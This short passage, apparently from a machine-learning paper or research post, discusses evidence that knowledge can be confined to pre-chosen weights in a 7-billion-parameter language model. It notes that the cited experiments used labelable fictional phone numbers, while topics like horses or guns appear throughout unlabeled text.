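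Boglioni and colleagues provide the closest evidence that a location chosen in advance can work in a language model. They reserved weights, rather than a direction in activation space, in a model with 7 billion parameters. But their experiments used fictional people's phone numbers, which appear only in text that the developers can label. Ordinary text often mentions horses or guns, and any unlabeled passage that does could teach the model about them outside the reserved location.
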